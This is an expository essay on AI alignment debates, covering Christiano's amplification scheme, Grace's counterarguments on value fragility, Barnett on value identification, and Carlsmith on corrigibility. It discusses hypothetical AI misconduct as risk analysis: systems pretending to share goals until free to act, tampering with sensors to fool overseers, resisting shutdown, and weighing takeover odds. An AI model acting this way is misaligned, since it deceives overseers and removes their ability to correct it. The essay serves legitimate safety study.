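Christiano accepted that his loop can do no better than letting the original person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to converge eventually on good enough answers, even if each has only a short time to think. This assumes both that human reflection goes well and that the copies preserve whatever makes it go well. Yudkowsky partly granted the first assumption. He thought a civilization of long-lived Christianos could do good things, but he saw no reason to expect the same from copies of less able people who each exist for a day.

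The Go comparison also shows the limits of an external check. A win condition corrects only errors that make the program lose games during training. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that superhuman game programs are still highly vulnerable to adversarial attack.

### Extreme situations

In 2018 Christiano also offered a $10,000 prize for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. One reader, who wasn't competing for it, objected that alignment depends mostly on decisions in extreme situations, because the existence of a powerful AI is itself an extreme situation. Engineers can't easily test the first copy in such situations. In the example of the personal assistant, they can check whether A0 schedules meetings as its user would, but not whether it would still act as the user would if it could overpower a government. A0 might therefore pass every check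 and still disagree with its user about everything else from the start.

This objection applies even after one round of copying, before errors can accumulate. It is extremal Goodhart applied to imitation, and better testing within the familiar range doesn't address it.

Christiano conceded that a copy would fall back on generic habits in unusual situations. He wanted it to remain corrigible there, which requires corrigibility to be a coherent idea that is easy enough to learn, and requires a way to prevent catastrophic failures outside the training range. He thought the first condition probably held, though this was far from certain, and he was less confident about the second. He has said that his scheme doesn't rely on corrigibility carrying over by itself from training to new situations.

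He had three kinds of method in mind for the worst case. In adversarial training, a second system searches for inputs that make the copy fail, and engineers train the copy on those inputs. In verification, they try to prove that no such input exists. Transparency means examining the network's internal workings for signs that it would behave badly under other conditions. An ordinary penalty for bad behaviour during training is not enough because, as *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* explains, it guarantees acceptable behaviour only on average and only in situations like those in training.

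Christiano illustrated the weakness of adversarial training by supposing that it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure. A day of searching would then find 16 failures, and a thousand days would find 26. If the finished system runs longer than the search did, or in more varied situations, it will fail in ways that nobody found during the search. He hoped to make failures easier to find in the search than in real use, for example by letting the searcher look inside the copy.

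He also hoped that an overseer that is reliable only on average could provide a worst-case guarantee. The overseer would repeatedly search for an input on which the copy behaves badly. If each search independently had a 10% chance of missing an existing flaw, six searches would all miss it one time in a million. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the overseer might do well on nearly every copy and fail on the one that matters. Repeating the search doesn't help if the overseer misses the same flaw every time.

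*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) describes a later, modest test of adversarial training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a filter to block story continuations in which someone gets injured. The attackers were unaided people, an automatic paraphraser and people with a rewriting tool. Training on successful attacks made the filter more robust to all three without affecting its performance on ordinary text. Redwood has since updated its announcement to say that the tone was too positive for "somewhat weak results". Robustness to known kinds of attacker is useful, but these gains fall far short of the guarantee Christiano needs, even for a property as simple as whether anyone gets hurt.

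### Where the two men were left

At the end of the MIRI exchange, Christiano called all of Yudkowsky's points legitimate difficulties and largely agreed with his account of them. He said that most of the same problems face other approaches to alignment and that he saw steady progress on his own approach. Yudkowsky thought the difficulties together meant that the scheme could not work unless it started with an aligned superintelligence, but he still recommended funding Christiano generously.

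In a related discussion, Yudkowsky said he expected networks trained on human judgements to be full of "weird squiggles", inputs that look ordinary but on which the network departs from what its trainers intended. He thought that more computing power, within reasonable limits, would not remove them and that a powerful optimizer would find them. Christiano replied that the copy only has to avoid irreversible harm, not match human judgement everywhere, and that it can leave a very wide margin around anything that might cause such harm. A critic answered that this margin is hard to define for an AI that does something as large as preventing a nuclear war, because many individually harmless decisions can go wrong in the same direction.

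Christiano roughly estimated a more than one-in-three chance that alignment methods, once they work, will keep working as AI systems grow. He took Yudkowsky to be more than 90% confident that they won't. Given these figures, Christiano could also have thought failure more likely than success.

They also disagreed about how much developers can learn from early failures. Christiano expected years of experiments on smaller systems whose mistakes would not be catastrophic. Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin*, his later list of reasons to expect disaster, that failure "on the first really dangerous try is fatal". Christiano's experiments would help with that first try only to the extent that small copies fail in the same ways as powerful ones.

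## The case that networks learn human concepts closely enough

The fragility argument assumes that machines will get human values wrong in damaging ways. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) thinks the best-known examples of such mistakes date from before deep learning. Her essay lists gaps in the usual argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival, and several concern how far a trained network's values would be from ours. She allows that someone may fill these gaps.

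### Leaving a feature out and getting it slightly wrong

Yudkowsky's examples delete one component of human value, such as boredom, and keep the rest. Grace replies that these examples show only that value is "not resilient to having components of it moved to zero", which she considers a weird meaning for "fragile". In that sense human faces are fragile too, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face.

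Networks that learn from photographs of faces, however, don't leave out the nose. Grace pointed to This Person Does Not Exist, a website of computer-generated portraits, and included eight without picking the best. Almost none of the site's faces have odd anatomy. She once saw a face made of neon green goo, but she guessed that developers who cared could make such failures quite rare.

A person who writes down human values from memory may leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face may leave out the nose. Grace suspects that writing values down was closer to the plan in 2009, when Yudkowsky published *Value is Fragile*, and that people remembered his conclusion without revising it for deep learning. She thinks the relevant errors for a network that learns to mimic something from a lot of data are small perturbations, and the boredom example implies little about those.

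She is right about the examples, but a network can omit a feature for a different reason than the child does. A network that generates faces reproduces noses because every photograph has one. A network that *scores* lives has to learn how much each feature contributes, which requires examples in which that feature varies. If every life in its training data contains plenty of variety, a scoring function that ignores repetition fits the data as well as the correct one. Language models are better placed to learn that repetition matters, since their training text includes many complaints about monotony.

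### The distance between trained and intended values

Grace uses d for the distance between the values an AI ends up with and the human-like values its developers trained it to have. If safety doesn't require d to be zero, the question is whether d is small enough.

Grace knows of two things that increase d. First, training uses a finite number of examples, so the learned function won't fit the true one exactly. Second, training might accidentally produce a system that has some other goal, understands its situation, and pretends to share the intended goal until it is free to act. Such a system's values could be almost anything, so d would probably be unacceptably large. Grace's optimism depends on avoiding such systems, and she doesn't argue that developers will avoid them.

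If they do, she finds it plausible that d is very small. More data reduces it. People also seem to learn their values substantially from examples, so the differences between people's values may come from a similar process and be of a similar size. Developers could probably make training more accurate than upbringing. She thinks that what AI systems have learned so far is intuitively close to the real thing, and that if an AI learned her values as well as networks have learned faces, it might carry them out better than she does.

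Grace also asks for a concrete description of disastrous values that are close enough to ours for a well-trained AI to have them. She wonders whether the AI would have a slightly different concept of justice, value satisfaction a little too much relative to joy, or conclude from our inaction that we want everything to stay as it is. One reader proposed an AI trained by negative utilitarians. It would cure diseases while it was weak and kill everyone once it was strong enough, since that would end all suffering. This meets her challenge, although this AI has learned its trainers' values correctly.

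There is also no agreed definition of d, a point the alignment researcher John Wentworth made about an earlier essay of Grace's. Two things that are close together in human concepts may be far apart in a network's internal representation, and nobody knows how to write down the human notion of closeness. A low error on test examples therefore may not be a measurement of d.

### Human values as a region

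Grace's case doesn't require an AI to match any one person exactly. People would probably still differ somewhat after reflecting for as long as they liked, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on accidents in how they reflected, so human values occupy a region in the space of possible values. Grace argues that if an AI's values fall within this region, its control of the long-run future would be no worse in expectation than control by people other than oneself. She admits that this could still be a huge loss for someone whose own values would produce a far better future and who had expected to control a small share of it.

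Grace also describes a larger region of values whose holders behave acceptably because of their incentives. Particularly evil people usually do nothing too objectionable because it isn't in their interest. She expects this region to be smaller for more capable creatures, but still of some size. An argument for doom therefore has to show that AI values will differ too much from human values, and nobody knows how large a difference that would take.

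The argument's weak point is its assumption that the whole region is acceptable. Carlsmith doubts that extreme optimization of one person's values would satisfy another. He notes that people want a good part of what they want for themselves, their families and their communities. Two complete egoists, Bob and Sally, have values of the same kind, but each wants things for a different person. An AI that learned this part of human nature perfectly would want things for itself, so it could be a terrible ruler even though its values were as human as anyone's.

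Selfish people are usually tolerable because other people can resist them, but the argument for fragility concerns an agent that nobody can resist. Carlsmith considers the more hopeful possibility that selfish wants saturate, meaning that more resources eventually stop helping to satisfy them, so someone with vast resources would spend most of them on impartial ends. He asks whether developers could make an AI's wants saturate too, if saturation is what exempts people from the fragility argument.

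Training can target the more generous part of the region. Grace's argument works better for an AI that learns from people's considered judgements about what is good than for one that learns to want whatever people want.

### The most facelike image

Nate Soares of MIRI answered the face analogy by asking to be woken when the "allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He agreed that AIs can work out what a face is, which he took to be Grace's point, but said that if someone asks an AI for the most facelike thing possible, the result isn't very human. He added that this was only one of many objections.

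The dispute that followed depends on how image generators work. The website that Grace cited uses a generative adversarial network, which trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real photographs, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, the generator needs only a new list of random numbers to produce a portrait.

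One of Grace's defenders thought the phrase "the faciest possible thing" was confused. He would interpret it as the most probable random input to a face generator. The input is a list of numbers, each drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, so the most probable input is all zeros. He fed zeros to StyleGAN2-ADA and got a normal face. Soares might instead have meant the image that a discriminator or classifier scores highest, but the defender objected that nobody uses face generators that way.

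A critic replied that the highest score is what matters if an AI is choosing outcomes. Although the most probable face is harmless, someone who wants a really good essay has no use for the most probable one. In a language model, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so five words at 0.5 each have a probability of about 0.03, compared with 0.5 for one such word. According to the critic, the most probable essay is therefore a single word, and correcting for length gives the same word over and over.

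Grace's defender then restated the analogy. Function A turns random numbers into realistic faces, and function B turns predicted states of the world into scores like those a person would give. Networks have learned A very well, so they can probably learn B. The critic answered that the counterpart of A would be a function that draws typical states of the world, not one that scores them. B is useful only because something will select the states with the highest scores, so B has to remain accurate under that selection, which is much harder than being accurate on the training distribution.

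Grace's green goo illustrates the difference. Suppose a generator produces one goo face in every 10,000. Someone who draws ten portraits has a 0.1% chance of getting one. Now suppose a learned scoring function gives goo a higher score than any real face, and a program searches 100,000 portraits from the same generator for the highest score. The program has a 99.995% chance of finding goo. If goo scored below real faces, the search would instead remove the few goo faces that sampling produces.

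The two sides were using "learned model of faces" in different senses, since it can mean either a network that generates faces or one that scores them. The critic's side showed that success at generating faces is not evidence that a learned score is safe to maximize. Later experiments that maximize image scores give evidence about how badly such scores fail. Grace's side showed that networks can learn a complicated human concept without leaving out anything obvious, which was the point of her analogy. Another participant made the same point, and doubted that succeeding at alignment requires a score that can withstand an arbitrarily capable adversary.

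People may have the same weakness. Grace's defender guessed that an image made to excite a person's face-detection circuits as much as possible would look horrible. Somebody else suggested that cartoons already exaggerate faces in this way and look fine. If the defender is right, a judge can respond most strongly to bizarre inputs and still be reliable, as long as nothing searches for those inputs.

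### Whether a powerful system has to maximize

Grace's essay gives separate reasons to doubt that AI systems will search this hard. A system can push the world towards some result without taking every opportunity to do so. She imagines a house-tidying robot made of a great many reflexes, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It would tidy reliably without looking for strange new ways to get a tidy house or trying to become more single-minded. Customers will also have some reason to prefer systems that maximize less if maximizing a slightly wrong goal has terrible side effects.

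Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept this for easy tasks such as driving. But they expect people to want AI for things that humanity as a whole can't currently do. A system that reliably does such things must, almost by definition, find new ways to do them. They argue that most of those ways include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people.

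They apply the same reasoning to faces. The face generator shows that AI can draw samples from an existing distribution, but there are no examples of superhuman performance to learn from. The obvious way to go beyond the examples is to optimize against a learned judge, and current judges aren't robust to that optimization.

Imitative amplification may avoid this problem, because the student copies decisions that no person could make alone and doesn't maximize a learned score. This is a reason to prefer imitation to a learned reward in the distillation step, but imitation helps only if the amplified system doesn't itself search for high scores. In AlphaGo Zero, the teacher is a tree search that relies on a network's evaluations. A student that faithfully copies such a teacher will reproduce whatever the search found, including moves that the network overrated.

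The model that scores outputs can also improve along with the model that produces them. In some forms of reinforcement learning, a critic scores an actor's actions, much as a discriminator scores a generator's images. The critic can learn from its mistakes while people keep supplying correct labels, but once the labels stop, the actor can drift towards actions that the critic overrates. One participant predicted that a face generator would likewise start to produce inhuman images if its training continued after the discriminator's had stopped. This prediction is not an experimental result, but it suggests that Grace's portraits are good partly because the discriminator kept learning throughout the generator's training.

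### Errors that more data doesn't remove

Jenner and Treutlein agree with much of Grace's argument. If V is within a small amount ε of U in *every* state of the world, then the best outcome by V is nearly the best by U, and the loss is at most proportional to ε. They also think the differences between people's goals in her examples are closer to this harmless kind. But they worry about a V that is almost perfect in cases people easily understand and completely wrong in some others.

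Their example comes from a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows. An AI tampers with every sensor that people use to monitor the world, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. A reward function trained on people's ratings will assign a high reward to this outcome, because people would rate it highly.

The point is easier to see if J(x) stands for the rating people would give outcome x on the evidence available to them. The total error then has two parts:

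U(x) − V(x) = [U(x) − J(x)] + [J(x) − V(x)]

More data of the same kind reduces the second part, at least for familiar outcomes, but not the first. Suppose the tampered outcome is worth 0 and looks like a 10. A network with unlimited data about people's ratings would learn to give it a 10, which would be correct by the standard of its training. Jenner and Treutlein therefore think that even a perfect prediction of how people would compare any two outcomes would be unsafe to optimize, and they don't regard the finite number of examples as the core issue.

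This is also where the face analogy is weakest. The AI researcher Ege Erdil pointed out that people are nearly perfect at recognizing faces but not at recognizing good states of the world or good plans. For faces, J and U are practically the same, so a network that learns J has learned U. But a network trained on our approval of plans learns which plans we would approve of, including some awful ones.

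Grace's argument still supports the narrower claim that networks can learn J closely. Closing the gap between J and U then requires improving the judgement they learn from. Amplification is meant to do that, but distillation can only pass on the judgement the teacher supplies.

### Knowing human values and caring about them

Many readers thought Grace had answered the wrong question. They said a superintelligent AI would of course know what people value, just as it would know chemistry, and that the difficulty is making it care. Jenner and Treutlein similarly say that an AI may know it isn't doing what people want, but that this won't help unless its developers can make it pursue its best understanding of what people want.

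Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that this reply skips a step. He separates three achievements:

- An AI understands human values if it has an accurate model of them somewhere inside. People may be unable to use the model, because the AI could lie about it or stay silent.
- Developers have solved value identification if they have an explicit function that tells them how good any outcome is, in a form they can consult.
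- An AI cares about human values if it acts to promote them.

Barnett agrees that MIRI's researchers never thought a superintelligence would fail to understand human values, and that they always expected it to be hard to make one care about them. But he argues that they also expected value identification to be hard. In one of Yudkowsky's parables, a person wishes for his mother to be out of a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that doesn't keep her safe. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and explained that Mickey's instructions left out other things he cared about.

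GPT-4, the OpenAI language model that was new when Barnett wrote, generally does what a user means and gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett claims that developers could soon ask a model of this kind whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's. The model's judgments would serve as an adequate function to give a machine, even if nobody yet knew how to make the machine pursue it. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human value.

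The timing matters more than who predicted what, because a superintelligence's knowledge of human values would arrive too late to help developers build it safely. Barnett guesses that MIRI's researchers expected machines to understand language only shortly before they became dangerous. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't predict language skills like GPT-4's so early, and that this changed some of their models of AI. Developers now have a usable, if imperfect, account of human values while they can still correct the systems that contain it.

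Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that at no point since 1996 had he thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to model reality accurately. Soares said he could only half see why it should matter that GPT-4 handles ethical problems about as well as other tasks. He recalled people arguing that an AI could of course read Wikipedia, observe humans and work out what they value, and that "the hard bit is in making it care". These replies deal mainly with whether an AI understands human values and whether it cares about them, while Barnett's claim was about the step in between.

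A stronger answer accepts the step but questions whether GPT-4 has taken it. Barnett describes value identification as finding a function that "can be optimized safely", but his evidence is that GPT-4 answers ordinary questions much as people would. One commentator argued that the need for an exact objective grows with optimization power, which brings back the problem of the literal-minded genie. This is the same dispute as the one about faces, except that GPT-4 is now the judge. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand more than human-level moral judgement, and points out that Yudkowsky's parable requires only the judgements a person would actually make. But how good the function must be depends on its use. Average human judgement is good enough for an adviser who comments on a few proposals, but may not be good enough for a filter that a powerful search has billions of chances to get past.

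A year later Barnett said he had worded the essay carelessly, and restated its main idea in terms of behaviour. People who wrote about AI safety around 2015 commonly imagined a system that would pursue a slightly flawed goal to its logical extreme. Language models don't usually do this. They carry out instructions roughly as the user intended, which takes more than understanding the instructions.

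This behavior is evidence against the older view, both about whether models know human values and about whether they care about them. But a model might behave this way because it shares the user's aims, because it has good habits that would fail in unfamiliar situations, or because it is pretending. Grace set pretending aside at the start, and ordinary conversations can't rule it out. The same uncertainty applies to distillation. A student that learns from a model's answers to moral questions will give similar answers, so value identification is comparatively easy to copy, but the answers alone don't determine what the student would pursue if it had the power to choose.

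MIRI usually cites evolution as its reason for expecting AI systems to understand what their designers intended without adopting it as a goal. Its 2017 research agenda observes that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't decide that contraceptives are abhorrent. Christiano considers natural selection a weak analogy and prefers animal breeding, because developers can shape training deliberately. If someone bred humans for friendliness and for accepting correction, he thinks they would quite likely have both traits across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only at a level far beyond present human abilities. A critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, has pressed MIRI to answer this argument, saying it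 would be a huge blow to the book's case if Christiano is right. The breeding analogy assumes that the breeders can tell friendly people from those who only act friendly.

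## The case that a nearly correct objective is tolerable

Even if networks never learn human values exactly, and extreme optimization of slightly wrong values would ruin the future, disaster follows only if some system optimizes that hard and people can't stop it. Several writers therefore accept that V will differ from U but argue that the difference need not be fatal.

### Values that a system doesn't maximize

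In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the demand for exactly right values is based on a mistaken view of what values are. On his account, a value is an influence on decisions that is active only in some situations. Someone who values candy has thousands of small dispositions, such as reaching for candy when it is in view, planning to get some when hungry, and salivating at the word. A person who stopped salivating at the word would still value candy, and so would a person who lost many of the other dispositions.

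Turner calls such influences nonrobust, because they can misfire in some situations. He thinks this is often fine. He imagines a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he stays in one holiday home. If the man knows this and is somewhere else, his better values will lead him to stay away.

The fragility argument depends on something that scores outcomes and picks the one with the highest score. Turner doubts that anything in a person's brain treats candy this way. Activating all of a person's dispositions toward candy as strongly as possible would probably take some bizarre stimulus, and a person who likes candy doesn't want to find it.

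He compares two ways for a mother to get her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, or about hard work itself. In the first case, the child has a reason to look for plans that fool her, so her judgement has to be right about every plan the child can think of. In the second case, a plan that fooled the child's own idea of hard work would lead to less hard work, so a child who can think about its own thinking would avoid looking for such plans.

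Turner sketches a planner of the second kind whose purpose is to make diamonds. It starts with the plan of doing nothing, generates five changes, adopts the first one that it predicts will yield more diamonds, and repeats until it can't find an improvement. It never searches all possible plans for the one with the highest score.

This planner could still come across a bad plan by accident. Turner accepts that if he ever considered a plan that maximally excited one of his values, he would be strongly inclined to pursue it, but he doesn't expect to consider one. The risk depends on how many plans a system considers. Suppose one plan in a million would fool the system's values. A system that considers a thousand plans has a 0.1% chance of meeting such a plan, and a system that considers ten million is almost certain to. If the second system's reflection steers it away from 99% of these plans,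 its chance falls to about 10%. Turner's argument works for powerful systems only if they get better at avoiding such plans at least as fast as they get better at searching.

Critics have also pointed out that an AI capable of difficult work must select strongly among possible actions, whatever its internal method, and that developers need some reason to expect this selection to favour good outcomes. An AI with bad enough values would compete with people for resources without needing to fool anyone. Turner agrees that a superintelligence that cared only about something like paperclips would kill everyone. His argument therefore helps most when the AI has all the right values in a slightly distorted form, and it doesn't help with the omitted values in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

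### Weak pseudo-agents

Grace reaches a similar conclusion without a theory of values. She calls a machine a "pseudo-agent" if it pushes towards particular goals but doesn't maximize any single utility function (a fixed score for outcomes). Exact maximization takes more computation than any physical system can do, so people are at best pseudo-agents too.

She describes a range of systems that starts with a thermostat. A better thermostat might also control the windows. The system at the far end would buy research, influence the culture and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. Weak pseudo-agents, such as her house-tidying robot, are lower in this range than people because they don't look for new methods or try to become more single-minded.

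Grace imagines an economy full of AI systems, where some trade stocks, some make films and some try to make Walmart profitable. The Walmart system forecasts sales and plans strategy as a person in that job would. It doesn't invent nanotechnology to manipulate customers' brains, because it wasn't designed to behave that way.

Jenner and Treutlein objected that hard tasks require new methods. Another objection is that weak systems won't stay weak. According to coherence arguments, an agent whose preferences don't fit one consistent utility function will sometimes act against its own interests. For example, it might pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it had at the start. An agent that noticed this would have a reason to make itself more like a maximizer.

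Grace accepts that this pressure exists but doubts that it always leads to maximization. Her example is an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The agent notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because valuing pears the same as bananas puts them below apples, yet the agent still prefers pears to apples. She suspects that failed repairs of this kind are rarer than successful ones, though she isn't sure.

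Grace points out that nobody has measured how strong the pressure toward goal-directedness is, or how much goal-directedness a disaster would require. Until somebody does, we can't infer from the pressure's existence alone whether it will cause a disaster within a given time.

However, it may not be enough for most systems to be weak. The more groups build advanced AI, the more likely one of them is to build a determined maximizer, and the others would then need AI strong enough to stop it. But one critic of Grace's essay argued that systems that are safe because they don't plan far ahead or look for unusual strategies may be poor at anticipating an opponent that does.

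### The argument of the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Its central claim, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes in full, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, sets out the core argument roughly as follows:

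1. AIs built with current techniques will have a complex tangle of strange drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour during training.
2. What such an AI most wants is a world that people would consider basically worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI will be able to take over the world and optimize hard for what it most wants.
4. A superintelligent AI built with current techniques will therefore take over and create a world that people would consider basically worthless.

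Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote the essay, sees a more general argument behind this one. It replaces "strange" with "not exactly right" and relies on the fragility of value. Yudkowsky has said that the book doesn't rely heavily on the fragility thesis, because he thinks current technology is too poor to produce a near miss. He expects an AI to get some parts of U roughly right on its training examples, but he expects the maximum of those parts, outside the training range, to be far from where the developers hoped. This is extremal Goodhart, so a proof that *small* errors are harmless wouldn't answer him.

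Carlsmith isn't sure about the first premise. He points out a flaw in MIRI's comparison with natural selection, which couldn't have made early humans care about genetic fitness directly because they had no concept of it. A language model learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean before developers begin to shape its behaviour, so these concepts are more likely to end up structuring its motives. Carlsmith also complains that people who treat a model's bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard rarely treat good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easy. One reader replied that, on Yudkowsky and Soares's view, the good behaviour is weak evidence, because an AI that cares only about reward will behave well as long as it can't escape its developers' control.

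Even so, Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that AI systems' motives are and will remain strange. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that extreme optimization of slightly wrong long-term goals leads to a worthless world, but he disagrees about what follows from this.

### Sovereign and corrigible AI

Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of AI that developers might try to build. A sovereign AI wants exactly what people would want on reflection, so people could let it optimize all the future galaxies even if they couldn't stop it. A corrigible AI doesn't want exactly what people want, yet somehow doesn't kill them and take over. Yudkowsky and Soares think corrigible AI is the better target for now, but they expect attempts to build it to fail.

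Carlsmith agrees that current techniques aren't good enough to build a sovereign, but he doesn't want one anyway. Even a sovereign with perfect values would take over the world, although it would then use its power well. He wants AI that follows instructions and doesn't go rogue. For him, going rogue includes resisting shutdown, resisting changes to its values and seizing power.

Whether an AI goes rogue depends, in Carlsmith's analysis, on how satisfied it is with the best permitted option, how much it wants the power it could gain, how much it dislikes a failed attempt, and how averse it is to the actions involved. Suppose an AI rates the best permitted option at 90, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. Let p be its chance of success and c its aversion to the attempt, in the same units. It makes the attempt only if

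100p − c > 90

With no aversion (c = 0), the system needs a better than 90% chance of success before it will make the attempt. With c = 5, it needs better than 95%. If c is 10 or more, it won't try even when success is certain, so c doesn't have to be exactly right. These thresholds are the same even if the world it rates at 100 is worthless to people.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that can never be fully satisfied, so the AI could always use a little more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this shows only that a takeover would have *some* benefit for the AI, which is enough to motivate one only if it has almost no downside for the AI. Monitoring and secure computer systems make a takeover less likely to succeed, which lowers its expected benefit, so a weaker aversion to taking over can outweigh it.

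Developers may also be able to limit how much an AI wants power. Carlsmith expects businesses to want AI that can pursue results over several years, but he sees little commercial demand for AI that cares about the whole future of the universe. An AI might plan ten years ahead because its instructions require it, without caring about the result for its own sake, and other copies would have different instructions. One reader objected that developers seem to be aiming for agents that act on people's behalf over longer and longer periods.

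### Judging actions instead of outcomes

The aversion in this example needs to attach to actions. An agent that wants as few lies as possible would tell one lie now to avoid telling five later. An agent that refuses to lie won't say anything it recognizes as a lie, even if refusing will predictably lead it to tell five lies later. Similarly, an AI that follows its current instructions will let people shut it down, even though it won't follow any instructions afterwards. An AI that tried to maximize its instruction-following over time would have a reason to resist.

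Agents of this kind don't maximize one fixed utility function, so they seem to be what coherence arguments warn against. Carlsmith thinks they can have consistent preferences at any moment, and he doesn't see why the theorems would rule out preferences that change over time. He also doubts that incoherence does much harm. A person who wants to succeed usually gains more from charisma and energy than from being impossible to trick into a circle of bad trades.

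Carlsmith expects motives like honesty to survive small errors better than long-term goals do. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If an honest AI would be safe, one that cares about schmonesty isn't automatically dangerous, because the two concepts may also match in the new cases that matter. Two people who care about honesty would also disagree about some far-fetched examples, and this rarely makes either of them untrustworthy.

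Carlsmith compares refusing rogue actions to recognizing cats. A network can reliably label unfamiliar photographs even if its concept of a cat isn't accurate enough to produce the most catlike image possible. He thinks refusing rogue actions is more like labelling than producing such an image, because an honest person rules out lies and then chooses what to say on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest thing to say.

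Even if an AI looked for the most schmonest action, the result might be odd without being a takeover. Power is useful for almost any long-term goal, but an AI usually doesn't need it to give its present action some property. Carlsmith says he has seen underdeveloped arguments that value is fragile, but no similar argument that corrigibility is. Such an argument would have to show that slightly different criteria, which produce identical behaviour in training and testing, would probably lead to catastrophic power-seeking.

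That puts the burden of proof on the other side, and the comparison with cats shows why that side may be able to meet it. Suppose an AI's check for rogue actions misses one in a thousand. If rogue plans come up only by chance, a miss is rare. But if the AI also has a hard long-term task and generates a million rogue plans that would help with it, about a thousand of them will pass the check. The AI's planning then puts optimization pressure on the check, even though the AI isn't trying to maximize anything about it.

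### Ways around a constraint

An AI that won't lie may still find a way to take over without saying anything that counts as a lie, and banning that method too leads it to the next one. People who write about AI risk call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem, and Carlsmith regards it as one of the two biggest problems for corrigibility.

The danger grows with the number of possible routes to a takeover. Suppose an AI's constraints independently block each route with 99% reliability. The chance that all of them are blocked is about 90% with ten routes and about 0.004% with a thousand. Carlsmith concedes that a powerful enough AI with ideal human virtues could face the same temptation, because among so many routes there might be one that breaks no moral rule. His proposal therefore depends on people keeping the number of routes small, and he is more hopeful about this for AI of intermediate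 ability than for a superintelligence.

The other big problem is how much weight to give a constraint. If it is too weak, a large enough prize outweighs it. If it is absolute, the AI may become obsessed with reducing the chance that anything it does counts as a violation, because every sentence has some chance of being a lie. Carlsmith would give constraints a large but finite weight. In the takeover example, c has to be above 10 but low enough that the AI still accepts jobs with a tiny risk of breaking a rule. Developers don't need to find an exact value, but they still have to choose one within this range.

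An AI that won't lie might build another AI that lies for it. Or it might come to understand the world in such different terms that its old concept of lying no longer applies to anything.

One reader argued that Carlsmith had changed the meaning of "corrigibility." The word originally meant a property that avoids any conflict between an AI's planner and its rules, whereas in Carlsmith's AI the two can conflict. The reader expected training to make the rules a thin layer around a planner that treats being told to stop as an obstacle.

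Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposes removing the conflict by making corrigibility the AI's only goal. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that a corrigible AI obeys the people in charge in careful, low-impact ways and volunteers information about what might be going wrong. It would have no other goal that rules would need to restrain. Harms considers even this plan very risky and thinks the most important thing is to stop the race to superintelligence.

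### From safe situations to dangerous ones

To test safely whether an AI refuses to take over, developers have to use situations where it can't succeed. Carlsmith wants them to make sure the AI isn't pretending in those tests, and then to study how its behaviour carries over to new situations until they can predict what it will do when it has a real opportunity.

He lists several ways this could go wrong. A real opportunity is a stronger temptation, a wider range of options may reveal that the AI's refusals were shallow, and greater intelligence may change how it thinks about ethics. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligence would constantly be in situations radically unlike its training, because it would be more intelligent and have more options.

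Carlsmith thinks developers could reduce the difference between an AI's training and its real work. They could increase its abilities only while it has no way to go rogue, then train and test it at its new level before giving it important work. They could also keep checking a random sample of its real work and train on the results. If the AI can't tell which tasks are in the sample, its unsupervised tasks are no different from those it trains on.

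In November 2025 he judged that models followed instructions fairly well in unfamiliar situations. He hoped that more capable AI of about the same reliability could do a great deal of useful work, including alignment research. Image recognition gave him some confidence that good behaviour can carry over to new situations, but he accepted that mislabelling a cat does little harm and that AI that might destroy the world has to meet a far higher standard. He called it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AI with strange drives to refuse power, and he wanted early systems to help find a way to avoid relying on it.

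### The basin of attraction

Carlsmith's argument gives an imperfect AI reasons not to do harm. In 2017 Christiano made a stronger claim, that an imperfect AI might help improve itself. He uses "corrigible" broadly, for an AI that helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. He argues that a sufficiently corrigible AI will tend to become more corrigible over time.

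Most agents would want their successors to share their goals, so an AI with a distorted version of people's values would normally pass the distortion on. A corrigible AI instead wants its successors to have the values that people want them to have. Even if it knows those values only approximately, it knows that people would prefer a better approximation. Many slightly different starting points would therefore lead to the same place. Christiano calls this set of starting points a broad basin of attraction, and says that developers should aim for the basin rather than one exact point.

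He thinks this needs no special mechanism if the AI acts on people's short-term preferences, since those include a preference for the AI to accept correction. If people are generally unhappy with how corrigible the AI is, it has misunderstood what they want now. Developers can correct that misunderstanding much sooner than an error about the distant future.

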